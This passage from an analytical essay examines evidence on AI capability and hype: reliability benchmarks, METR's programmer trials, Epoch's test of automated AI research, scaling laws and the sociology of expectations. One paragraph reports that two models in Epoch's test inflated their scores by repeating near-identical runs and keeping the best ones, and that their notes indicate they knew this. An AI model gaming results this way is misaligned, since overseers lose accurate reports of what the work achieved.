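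Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a group four times. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from those six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. A question with five correct answers out of six therefore scores 5/15, or 33%, although the model's accuracy on it is 83%. The group's score is the product of the scores for its four questions.

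OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% when it had to be right every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try but only 63.0% when it had to be right every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra would have done much worse if its mistakes had been random, because 0.978 to the 16th power is about 0.70. It did better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right. A company can find constant failures by testing and send those cases to a person. Occasional failures are much harder to catch, so they are a bigger reason for people to keep checking the work.

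The exam does not show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people tried the original question in each group, and 90.8% of their answers were right, a lower share than the best models achieved on a single try. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly and that some earlier model had failed. They also never asked people to answer the same question repeatedly. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results raise more concern about warehouse robots than about programs that write proofs.

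### Do programmers finish sooner?

A randomised trial can test whether a product helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After the programmers described each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

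Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The experts' predictions were badly wrong, but they were about a product. During the same year, the best score on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 55% to about 81%. The trial doesn't cast doubt on that score, and Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere. The programmers in the trial knew the code extremely well and worked on large projects with strict standards. Someone new to a small project might have benefited much more.

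The trial's most lasting lesson may be that a survey in which employees say AI saves them time is poor evidence that it does. Experienced programmers in the trial badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

#### The follow-up

METR (2026), the testing organisation that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

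The second trial was hard to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, but considers the data very weak evidence of how large.

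The programmers' reluctance does not prove that AI made them faster, since the first group had also believed this when it was false. But METR also expected a real improvement on other grounds, and the 18% saving among the original programmers also suggests one.

Speeding up individual programmers doesn't always speed up their team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individuals were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. Some of the time saved in writing code was apparently offset by extra work for the people who check and repair it.

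### Has AI sped up discovery?

In August 2026 METR asked whether the overall rate of public discoveries had risen, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. The answer varied widely by field.

The clearest rise was in disclosed security flaws. Maintainers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI systems found at least 18 of those 39. The number of flaws disclosed in the web browser Firefox rose from 210 to 342 over a similar period. But the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used grew much more slowly, so the counts of new flaws overstate the immediate change in danger.

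METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but it had trouble measuring the change, and that autumn's proofs soon made its figures out of date. It found no clear speedup in seven long-running efforts to improve software and algorithms, such as making a chess program stronger or training a small network faster, even though AI had contributed records to two of them.

The last finding is hard to explain. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended ones, but that doesn't seem to explain it, because a computer can easily check whether a program runs faster. METR suggests that people may have spent much more money on finding security flaws than on optimisation, that optimisation may suit the models less well, or that companies may keep speed improvements secret. AI agents gathered the data, and METR expects that some errors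 remain.

#### Inventing a training method

Several AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do such research. Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

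On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten runs typically beats the average by about one and a half standard deviations even if the method is useless. The models' working notes indicated that this would inflate the scores.

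Slow diffusion can't explain this failure, because the test involved no customers, regulators or reluctant managers. The failure is direct evidence against any claim that these models could replace AI researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* similarly found that agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions but made little progress on the questions themselves.

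However, Epoch compared the models with only one human method, and newer models came out before it finished. The newer models did better but still did not fully match the method, which they had probably learned about in training. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast". In November METR also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The October result is good evidence about what two models could do, but a poor guide to what their successors will do in 2028.

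### What economists expect from capable AI

Many economists expect AI to become very capable without changing economic growth much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks.

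On average, the economists gave moderate progress a 47% chance and rapid progress 14%. Their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year for 2025 to 2029, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. When they were asked to assume rapid progress, the median rose only to 3.3%. Their most common reason for expecting small effects was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly.

Karger and colleagues then broke down the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Only 0.3% of it came from disagreement about how capable AI would become, while 16.1% came from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth. The rest, about 84%, came from each economist's own uncertainty.

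The first figure is so small partly because the economists expected even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by little more than a tenth of a point. When they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged more widely, from 2.9% to 4.5%.

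Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may be about AI itself, because two people could read the same scenario and imagine different machines. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. It also closed before most of the mathematical results of 2026.

Even so, the forecasts show why growth figures are a bad test of claims about capability. Assuming rapid progress in AI, the typical economist was 80% confident that growth would be between 1.2% and 5.5%. Growth of 2.5% falls well inside that range, so we could not infer from it whether AI had overtaken people at most tasks.

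### Overpriced shares and real technology

A fall in AI share prices would be an even worse test. A share price depends on how much profit investors expect, how soon, and which company they think will earn it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 of profit is worth about $62 today if it arrives in five years and $24 if it arrives in 15. Investors who learn of this ten-year delay should therefore cut the price they will pay by more than 60%, even if nobody exaggerated what the technology can do. Investors can also lose money because competition passes the benefits on to customers.

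During the internet boom, investors paid far too much for shares in a technology that worked. The Nasdaq index, which consists mostly of technology companies, fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Many of the companies had no realistic way to make a profit, but the computers and networks were already useful. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

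A bubble can also include companies that lie about their products, but a falling price doesn't show which ones did. High revenues don't prove that a product helps, either, because customers can be wrong about how much they benefit, as METR's programmers were. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was almost double what even enthusiasts had forecast, which shows only that customers wanted the products.

### Telling slow diffusion from overstated capability

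If slow diffusion explains a delay, the system should work when outsiders test it on ordinary cases, and the organisations that remove the obstacles should benefit first. A new company with no old procedures to change should benefit sooner than a large, established one. Existing users should also use the system more each year, and for harder work.

If the capability was overstated, removing the obstacles won't help much. Willing users will get poor results and give up, or the system will fail on data from a new site. The maker may need hidden staff to keep it running, as Facebook did with its assistant M. The clearest evidence is a failure in a test like Epoch's, where the system had all the time and equipment it was supposed to need.

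METR's first trial falls in between. The programmers had the tools and permission to use them, so the usual obstacles to adoption can't explain why they were slower. But only 44% had used Cursor before, and learning to use a tool well is part of diffusion. The experts clearly overestimated how much the tools of early 2025 would help these programmers, though the trial alone can't show how much practice would have changed the result.

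The length of the delay matters too. Suppose someone thinks a capability is equally likely to be real or overstated. If it is real, there is an 80% chance of no visible benefit after two years, and if it is overstated, a 95% chance. Seeing no benefit by then should lower the probability that it is real only from 50% to 46%, since 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95) is about 0.46. If a real capability had only a 20% chance of showing no benefit after ten years, and an overstated one still had a 95% chance, seeing no benefit by then would lower the probability from 50% to 17%. People who blame a delay on diffusion should therefore say early on how long they expect the delay to last.

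## Did AI succeed because people believed and invested in it?

Belief and investment largely decided when researchers built large AI systems and how big they made them, but they don't explain why the systems worked. Sociologists of expectations argue that promises came true because people believed them, the belief attracted money, and the money made them true. This idea, commonly called a self-fulfilling prophecy, explains bank runs very well and partly explains advances in computer chips. For AI, the best test of it is the scaling laws, which are formulas for how much a language model improves as its makers use more computing power.

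### A false belief that comes true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term, described an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and within two days the bank has failed.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "in the beginning, a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. The word "false" matters because he was explaining a particular mistake. When a rumour that a bank will fail causes it to fail, whoever spread the rumour will point to the failure as proof of having been right all along, although the bank would have survived for years if nobody had believed the rumour.

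Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, turned the definition into a test by asking what would have happened if people had believed something else. If the depositors had trusted the sound bank, it would have survived. Biggs allows the belief to be "false or arbitrary", because sometimes nothing makes it true or false at the start. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the cause and think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

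Many technology promises that people call self-fulfilling don't meet these conditions. Suppose an engineer promises a better battery, raises money and builds it. If the battery was possible, the promise wasn't false when the engineer made it. Everyone also knows that the money paid for the laboratory, so nobody mistakes the cause. The engineer's plan worked, but it would be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense only if the promise had no basis until people believed it.

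### How using a theory can make it truer

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew finer distinctions while studying finance, and *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?* (Ortmann, 2026) quotes his definitions. Generic performativity means only that people in an economy use a theory. Effective performativity means that using the theory affects what happens. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using the theory makes the economy more like it. Counterperformativity means that using the theory makes the economy less like it.

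MacKenzie's main example of the Barnesian kind is a 1973 formula for pricing options, which are contracts that let someone buy or sell a share at a fixed price. One of its inventors, Fischer Black, sold sheets of calculated prices that traders used on the exchange floor. Traders could sell options priced above the figure on the sheet and buy those priced below it, and these trades pushed market prices towards the formula's. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded that the theory succeeded because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it described a pattern that was already there.

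Wide use doesn't always have this result. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) reviews MacKenzie's book on the subject, which also covers a theory that links a share's expected return to how strongly its price moves with the whole market. Investors adopted the theory and used it to judge fund managers, but its fit with the data did not improve.

MacKenzie himself rejected what he called the "crude claim" that any formula could have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Unal, Polillo and colleagues, including MacKenzie, make the same point in *The modes of performativity* (2025). They write that success takes more than declarations and depends on conditions such as credibility and how receptive the people and devices are.

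A market can come to resemble a theory about it because it consists of what people do. Merton pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't influence its orbit. Markets and comets differ in what Ortmann calls "referent malleability", the degree to which a statement can change the thing it is about. Computer chips and neural networks fall somewhere in between, since people build them but can't change how electrons behave by agreement.

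### Moore's law

The standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted this would continue for ten years, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, later said the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as van Gerven reports in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

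According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Intel could not keep to Moore's law alone because it relied on other companies for its materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and later international roadmaps, which fixed the direction and pace of work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the firms and laboratories depended on each other but could not see all of each other's work, so they needed a common target. A company could start designing a machine years ahead, trusting that another would have the right chemicals ready for it.

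Some sociologists have gone much further. According to reading notes posted under the names of Disco and van der Meulen (2009), the law's validity "cannot be understood from the technical procedures by which the chips are made". On this view, the law held because people in industry, science and government judged their work by it and aimed for the values it predicted.

But a shared target is useful only if people can reach it. Suppose aircraft makers had agreed in 1965 to double the speed of airliners every two years. Airliners then flew at about 900 kilometres an hour, so by 1975 they would have had to reach 28,800, faster than a satellite in low orbit. No roadmap could have made that possible. Chipmakers were luckier, because for decades a smaller transistor was also faster and cheaper and used less power. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls the law a self-fulfilling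 prophecy but also mentions the special properties of silicon.

In the mid-2000s, physical limits meant that chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, and processor speeds stopped rising quickly. In the following decade Intel, which had done more than anyone to promote Moore's law, brought out one generation of chips several years late, even though it still had plenty of money and strong reasons to keep up.

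Moore also adjusted his target to fit the results, doubling the interval in 1975. Mollick (2006) finds the praise for the law "curiously out of place" beside its actual performance. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) adds that investors would have given up on Moore's law if other inventions had not kept turning better chips into products that people wanted. So belief in the law depended on the results as much as it produced them.

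By Biggs's test, belief affected the pace. If the industry had expected a doubling every four years, companies would have ordered equipment later and chips would have improved more slowly. But expecting a doubling every month would not have made chips improve that fast. The industry's belief set the pace only within the limits of physics, which makes this a bounded case of Barnesian performativity. Because most engineers knew they were working to a target, it resembles a convention such as driving on the left more than a bank run.

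### The scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020 a team mostly from OpenAI published a similar kind of trend for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). The team trained models ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Parameters are the adjustable connection strengths in a neural network. The team then measured each model's loss, which shows how well it predicts the next piece of a text. For each piece, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A model that always gave the right piece a 10% chance would have a loss of about 2.30.

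Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss *L* depends on the computing power *C* used in training:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050

Here *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. In the example, this would reduce the loss from 2.30 to 2.05, which corresponds to giving the right piece a 13% chance instead of 10%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing.

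This looks like a poor return, but the trend held steady while computing increased about a hundred-million-fold. A company could train small, cheap models and extend the line through their losses to estimate the loss of a much more expensive model before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better, but noted that the trend must eventually flatten.

OpenAI soon tested this by training the far larger GPT-3, an expense the curve had justified. GPT-3's loss came out close to the extended line. If it had been far above the line, the curve would have been wrong, and OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for building anything bigger.

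Investors hoped for new abilities as well as a lower loss. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a "Scaling Hypothesis", the expectation that larger versions of existing and foreseeable techniques will keep producing abilities that current systems lack. The scaling laws supported only part of this expectation, because they predict the loss but not success at particular tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that scaling laws now inform major investment decisions, but that economic returns may not rise as smoothly as the technical measures. Its example is GPT-4.5, which improved in line with the scaling laws but was not worth its cost, and which OpenAI discontinued.

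*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares the scaling laws with Moore's law, an expectation that organised investment. If a training run costs $100 million and efficiency doesn't improve, three more tenfold increases in computing would raise the cost to $100 billion. Companies can keep scaling only if engineers repeatedly find ways to get more computing for the same money. A shared belief in scaling can coordinate that work, as roadmaps did in the chip industry.

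Belief may even help models perform as well as the curve predicts. An engineer whose model falls short of the prediction will probably suspect a mistake, look for it and train the model again, while an engineer with no expectation might accept the bad result. This would be a mild form of Barnesian performativity, but it can improve the model only if there is a mistake to find.

Belief in scaling could also make the 2020 formula less accurate, an effect MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. The formula assumes a large enough supply of text, but companies that act on the formula use up that supply and could run short.

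### A rule that people followed and that was wrong

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any increase in computing for a bigger model and only a little for more text. With ten times the computing, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Other developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, Google DeepMind's Gopher and a model called Jurassic had between 175 and 280 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less text.

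Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways. By all three estimates, the two should grow about equally, so with ten times the computing, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

They traced the error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had run their experiments. During training, a computer adjusts a model in steps that usually get smaller towards the planned end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of step sizes for every model, so measurements taken partway through made shorter runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Most of the models were also very small.

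Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many, but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on the exam benchmark MMLU, over seven points higher, the result that the forecasters of 2021 had badly underestimated. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other researchers have confirmed that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

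This episode is hard to explain if belief makes promises come true. For about two years, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world acted on the rule that a model's size matters much more than the amount of text it is trained on, and this did not make the rule true. The same laboratories also believed, correctly, that more computing would lower the loss. Both beliefs came from the same paper and guided the same spending, so the reason only one was true must lie in how neural networks learn.

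The belief did help to hide its own error for a while. Because the largest models were all trained on similar amounts of text, developers couldn't compare them with a model of that class trained on far more. Each bigger model did better than the last, which seemed to confirm the rule. This part fits Merton's warning that a false belief can produce evidence in its own favour. But a single well-designed comparison was enough to expose the mistake, whereas in a bank run, showing that the rumour was false can't save the bank once everyone has taken their money out.

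### What the money explains

The case that AI succeeded because of belief has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Belief in AI brought in money.
2. AI could not have succeeded without the money.
3. Therefore, belief caused the success.

The first premise leaves out what caused the belief. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Large investments came after people had seen the result. Between 2020 and 2026, each new model likewise gave investors a reason to fund the next one or to decline. The second premise is true of large language models, which nobody could have trained on a small budget.

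The conclusion is true in a limited sense. If nobody at OpenAI had believed in scaling, GPT-3 would not have existed in 2020. But the same two premises are true of Watson Health. IBM's belief in medical AI brought in the money, and the business could not have succeeded without it, yet its cancer software did not work as IBM had claimed. Belief and money enabled both companies to try, so they can't explain why GPT-3 worked and IBM's cancer software didn't.

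People can invest in something because they believe a prediction without their belief making the prediction come true. In 1986 a European space probe flew past Halley's comet and photographed its nucleus. Governments had paid for the probe because astronomers predicted that the comet would return. The photographs depended on that money, but the comet would have returned whether or not governments believed the astronomers.

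Medical researchers can separate the effect of a belief from that of a drug. Biggs describes experiments in which some patients knew they were getting a painkiller while others received it through a drip without being told. The difference in their pain was due to belief. We can imagine the same experiment for scaling. If OpenAI had given a sceptic its code, data and chips in 2020, and the sceptic had trained GPT-3 the same way, the loss would have been practically the same, although the sceptic would not have paid for the training.

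Belief and money sometimes produce the promised result, at least for a time. Charles Ponzi, who ran a fraud in Boston after the First World War, promised investors a 50% profit in 45 days from trading postal coupons, but he never seriously tried to trade them. He paid early investors their profits with later investors' money, which persuaded more people to join until the scheme collapsed. Biggs treats the scheme as a natural experiment because the investment itself could not create any value.

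The price of an AI company's shares can rise in a similar way, even without any fraud, because each buyer's confidence encourages the next. But while new investors can pay for more attempts at a mathematical proof, their money can't make a wrong proof pass a computer check.

Belief probably had the most effect on when AI reached its goals and which methods were used. More money allowed companies to build bigger models sooner, so if investors acted on a forecast that AI would reach some goal by 2026, the forecast may have helped bring the date forward. Investors who put their money into scaling also had less to spend on other approaches. Some of those might have worked as well or better, but we can't tell from the success of large language models whether they would have.

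## Can the sociology of expectations explain promises that came true?

The sociology of expectations can explain how a promise that came true attracted supporters, but not why the promised thing worked. This limitation matters a great deal to someone who uses the theory to argue that AI is hype, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how engineers raise money.

Sociologists built the theory from case studies, and many of the best-known cases ended in disappointment. Readers who learn about promises from these cases may come to assume that promises are false. They then see a promise that came true as an exception and attribute it to luck or a self-fulfilling prophecy.

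Suppose engineers make 100 promises and keep half of them. If sociologists study 20 of the broken promises and five of the kept ones, 80% of the published cases will be failures. Even if every case study is accurate, a reader who takes 80% as the usual failure rate will overestimate the true rate, which is 50%.

### Which cases did sociologists choose?

In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) looked back at old forecasts of how information and communication technology would change traffic and transport. They identified seven features that point to pitfalls in such forecasts or to things that forecasters neglect. But a list drawn from failures can't show which features caused them, because the forecasts that came true may also have had those features.

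In *De invloed van de informatiemaatschappij op verkeer en vervoer* (1997), an earlier background report for the Dutch transport ministry, Geels and Smit compared old forecasts with later developments and asked what affects whether an expectation comes true. This was a better question, because answering it requires studying successes as well as failures.

Van Lente and colleagues compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which are materials that carry electricity without loss and need less extreme cold than older superconductors. They found that the patterns varied a lot, and that how well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For example, a failed product may do little damage if investors still believe in the field as a whole.

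These three cases are not all failures. *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) said that internet telephony had long been in the trough but was finally recovering through "real-world deployments", and people now make calls over the internet every day. Regulators have approved gene therapies for several inherited diseases, though much later than early enthusiasts had hoped. High-temperature superconductors have found some uses but have not transformed the power grid. Joly and Le Renard studied promises about genetics and nuclear energy, which have also had mixed results.

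The objection is wrong if it means that sociologists have studied only failures. It is more accurate about how they frame the successes they study, since internet telephony entered the literature as an example of hype. The field mostly lacks comparisons between a promise that came true and a similar promise, with similar backing, that did not.

Memory may distort the record further by making people recall even some successes as hype. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes the investor who reviewed Gartner's old charts and concluded that the typical technology did not start out overhyped and succeed later. He suggests that people think it did because they tend to misremember the technologies they use today as having followed that path.

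### The symmetry principle

Sociologists have a good reply to the objection. In 1976 David Bloor, a sociologist of scientific knowledge, argued for the symmetry principle, under which researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause.

In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, and in 1903 René Blondlot reported N-rays, which turned out not to exist. A sociologist who follows Bloor would ask the same questions about belief in both, such as who had repeated the experiment and whom other physicists trusted. The sociologist would not say that physicists believed in X-rays because X-rays are real, but in N-rays because French scientists wanted a discovery of their own. Observation can be part of the explanation as long as it can explain mistakes too, since Blondlot's supporters also believed what they thought they had seen.

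In *Towards Hype Studies*, the closing chapter of their 2026 book *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams apply the principle to hype, which they want researchers to study without assuming in advance that it is true or false. Hype may mislead people and create bubbles, or it may help them cooperate, and researchers should find out when it does which. On this view, the theory also applies to promises that came true, because it does not depend on whether expectations are accurate.

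This answers the objection, but the sociology of expectations then can't show on its own that AI is hype. Suppose two start-ups each promise a blood test for cancer. Both impress investors, hire scientists and win a government contract, but only one has tested its product on thousands of patients. A sociologist who studies how the companies recruited support may find no difference between them. To call the other start-up's promise hype, someone has to look at the medical evidence and judge that the company was too confident.

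A writer therefore can't appeal to symmetry when somebody mentions a promise that came true, and then use the same theory to dismiss the next AI product as hype. Pollock and Williams face a similar problem. They argue that industry analysts' ratings and briefings make buyers less likely to act on unreliable evidence. Testing this claim about accuracy would require comparing the analysts' judgements with what happened. Pollock and Williams grant that the extent of the change still has to be shown.

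### Results that came early or that nobody promised

The olympiad gold medal of 2025 is a hard case for the theory. The goal was public and had a prize fund, so the theory can help explain why several teams tried to reach it. But the medal surprised forecasters and even many researchers at OpenAI. If expectations had set the pace, as roadmaps did for computer chips, the medal should have come about when people expected it, so something else must explain why it came early.

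A defender could reply that a few people inside the companies expected more than everyone else, and that their confidence was what counted. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because after almost any success you can find someone who expected it.

GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples is even harder for the sociology of expectations to explain, because nobody had promised it. Geels and Smit argue that sweeping promises help to get work on a technology started and naturally give way to more down-to-earth assessments. With GPT-3, most of the sweeping promises about language models came after the result. The old promise of thinking machines had helped to pay for OpenAI, so the theory can explain why the laboratory existed. It can't explain why the research succeeded, because the same promise would have funded a laboratory that found nothing.

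ChatGPT raises a related problem. University of St Andrews' *Don't believe the GenAI hype* (2026) describes a study of 200,000 posts on X from the first five months after ChatGPT's launch. Anna Brattström and Hassan Hamadi found "an unusual event" that did not follow the usual patterns, and the university describes it as mass learning in real time. People who post on X about a new chatbot are not typical of the public. Still, this case might differ from xenotransplantation because patients could not try that for themselves, whereas anyone with an internet connection could test a claim about ChatGPT in a minute. The product's abilities therefore directly affected what people expected from it, and a theory that leaves this out will explain their expectations poorly.

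### When low expectations hold work back

Expectations can also be too low. Dandurand and colleagues list the claim that "strongly negative expectations kill technological exploration" among the field's general propositions. Neural networks are a good test of this claim because most AI researchers held them in low regard before 2012.

Part of their poor reputation came from a mathematical proof. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed the perceptron, an early neural network. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that it could not learn some simple tasks. The best-known example is "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0.

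The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, *w*₁ or *w*₂, and adds the results. Its output is 1 if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. Exclusive or sets four conditions:

- If only the first input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- If only the second input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* ≥ 0.
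- If both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A network with another layer can compute exclusive-or. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, a second can detect that both are, and the output can be 1 when only the first unit is active. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons would be "sterile", but they did not prove it.

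Many people nevertheless concluded that researchers had to abandon neural networks. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that this became the official view because symbolic AI, a rival approach whose programs follow explicit rules, was becoming established and controlled resources and authority. Researchers could have read the evidence differently, and people rewrote the official history of the debate after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Olazaran's account is a good example of symmetry because it explains the rejection without assuming that the critics were shortsighted fools.

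#### How much time did pessimism cost?

Low expectations could have delayed neural networks only in years when the networks would have worked if more people had tried. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *The perceptron controversy* argues that early neural-network hardware would have been unavoidably expensive because it needed so much silicon. A website comment is weak evidence, but a rough calculation supports the claim. The two graphics cards that trained the ImageNet winner in 2012 could together do about 3.2 trillion calculations a second. The Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of 1985, could do about 1.9 billion. Work that the cards could do in six days would have taken the Cray more than 25 years, and nobody in 1985 had a million labelled photographs to train on.

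Pessimism better explains the last few years before 2012. By 2010 researchers had the photographs, the basic training method and affordable graphics cards. Three people in Toronto then won the contest with equipment that any computer science department could have bought. If more groups had been trying, one might have succeeded a year or two sooner. Low expectations may also have slowed the development of better methods before that, but that effect is much harder to measure.

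Pessimism can be performative, and in one respect it is more powerful than optimism, because refusing to fund an experiment can prevent any result, while funding it can't determine what the result will be. A funder who believes that neural networks don't work, and so supports none, will see none succeed and may take this as proof. That is closer to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy than most technological promises are. But the funder's pessimism only delays the discovery, because it doesn't change what neural networks can do, and somebody else may run the experiment.

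The low expectations did not stop the research either. Between 2017 and 2019, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One, identified by a pseudonym, recalled that before deep learning took off there were "lots of us working with neural networks, making incremental progress".

Galanos's interviewees also disagreed about how much damage earlier pessimism had done. In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI research in Britain. The interviewee who remembered the incremental progress said the report had "killed off" work on neural networks. Another, who was a visiting fellow in Edinburgh then, thought people exaggerated its effect. He blamed feuds between AI research groups competing for money, and problems that had turned out harder than researchers had predicted in their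 grant applications.

#### Modest expectations that help

Work can go ahead even when expectations are low. *Sociology of Low Expectations* (Gardner, Samuel and Williams, 2015) describes a year-long study of a British hospital team that treated children with dystonia, a disorder that causes painful involuntary muscle contractions. The team used deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to part of the brain. Families had often seen videos of dramatic improvements, and some parents hoped that a child who had never spoken would learn to talk. The clinicians told them this was unrealistic and agreed on smaller goals with each family.

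Gardner and colleagues call this "recalibration" and argue that it helped the treatment survive, since families who expected a miracle would have judged a modest improvement a failure. They studied only one team. Lower goals are also easier to meet, so a family's satisfaction is weak evidence of how well the treatment works. But their study shows that a new treatment can depend on modest expectations as well as high ones.

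Gardner and colleagues are less convincing about the warnings that American biotechnology companies must give investors in documents filed with the financial regulator. They call these pessimistic forecasts "not performative" because the companies want to avoid the futures they describe. But depositors who start a bank run don't want the bank to fail either, and the run can still make it fail. Whether a statement is performative depends on whether it changes the outcome, not on what the speaker wants. Investors may ignore the warnings because every company has to give them, but researchers would have to check this.

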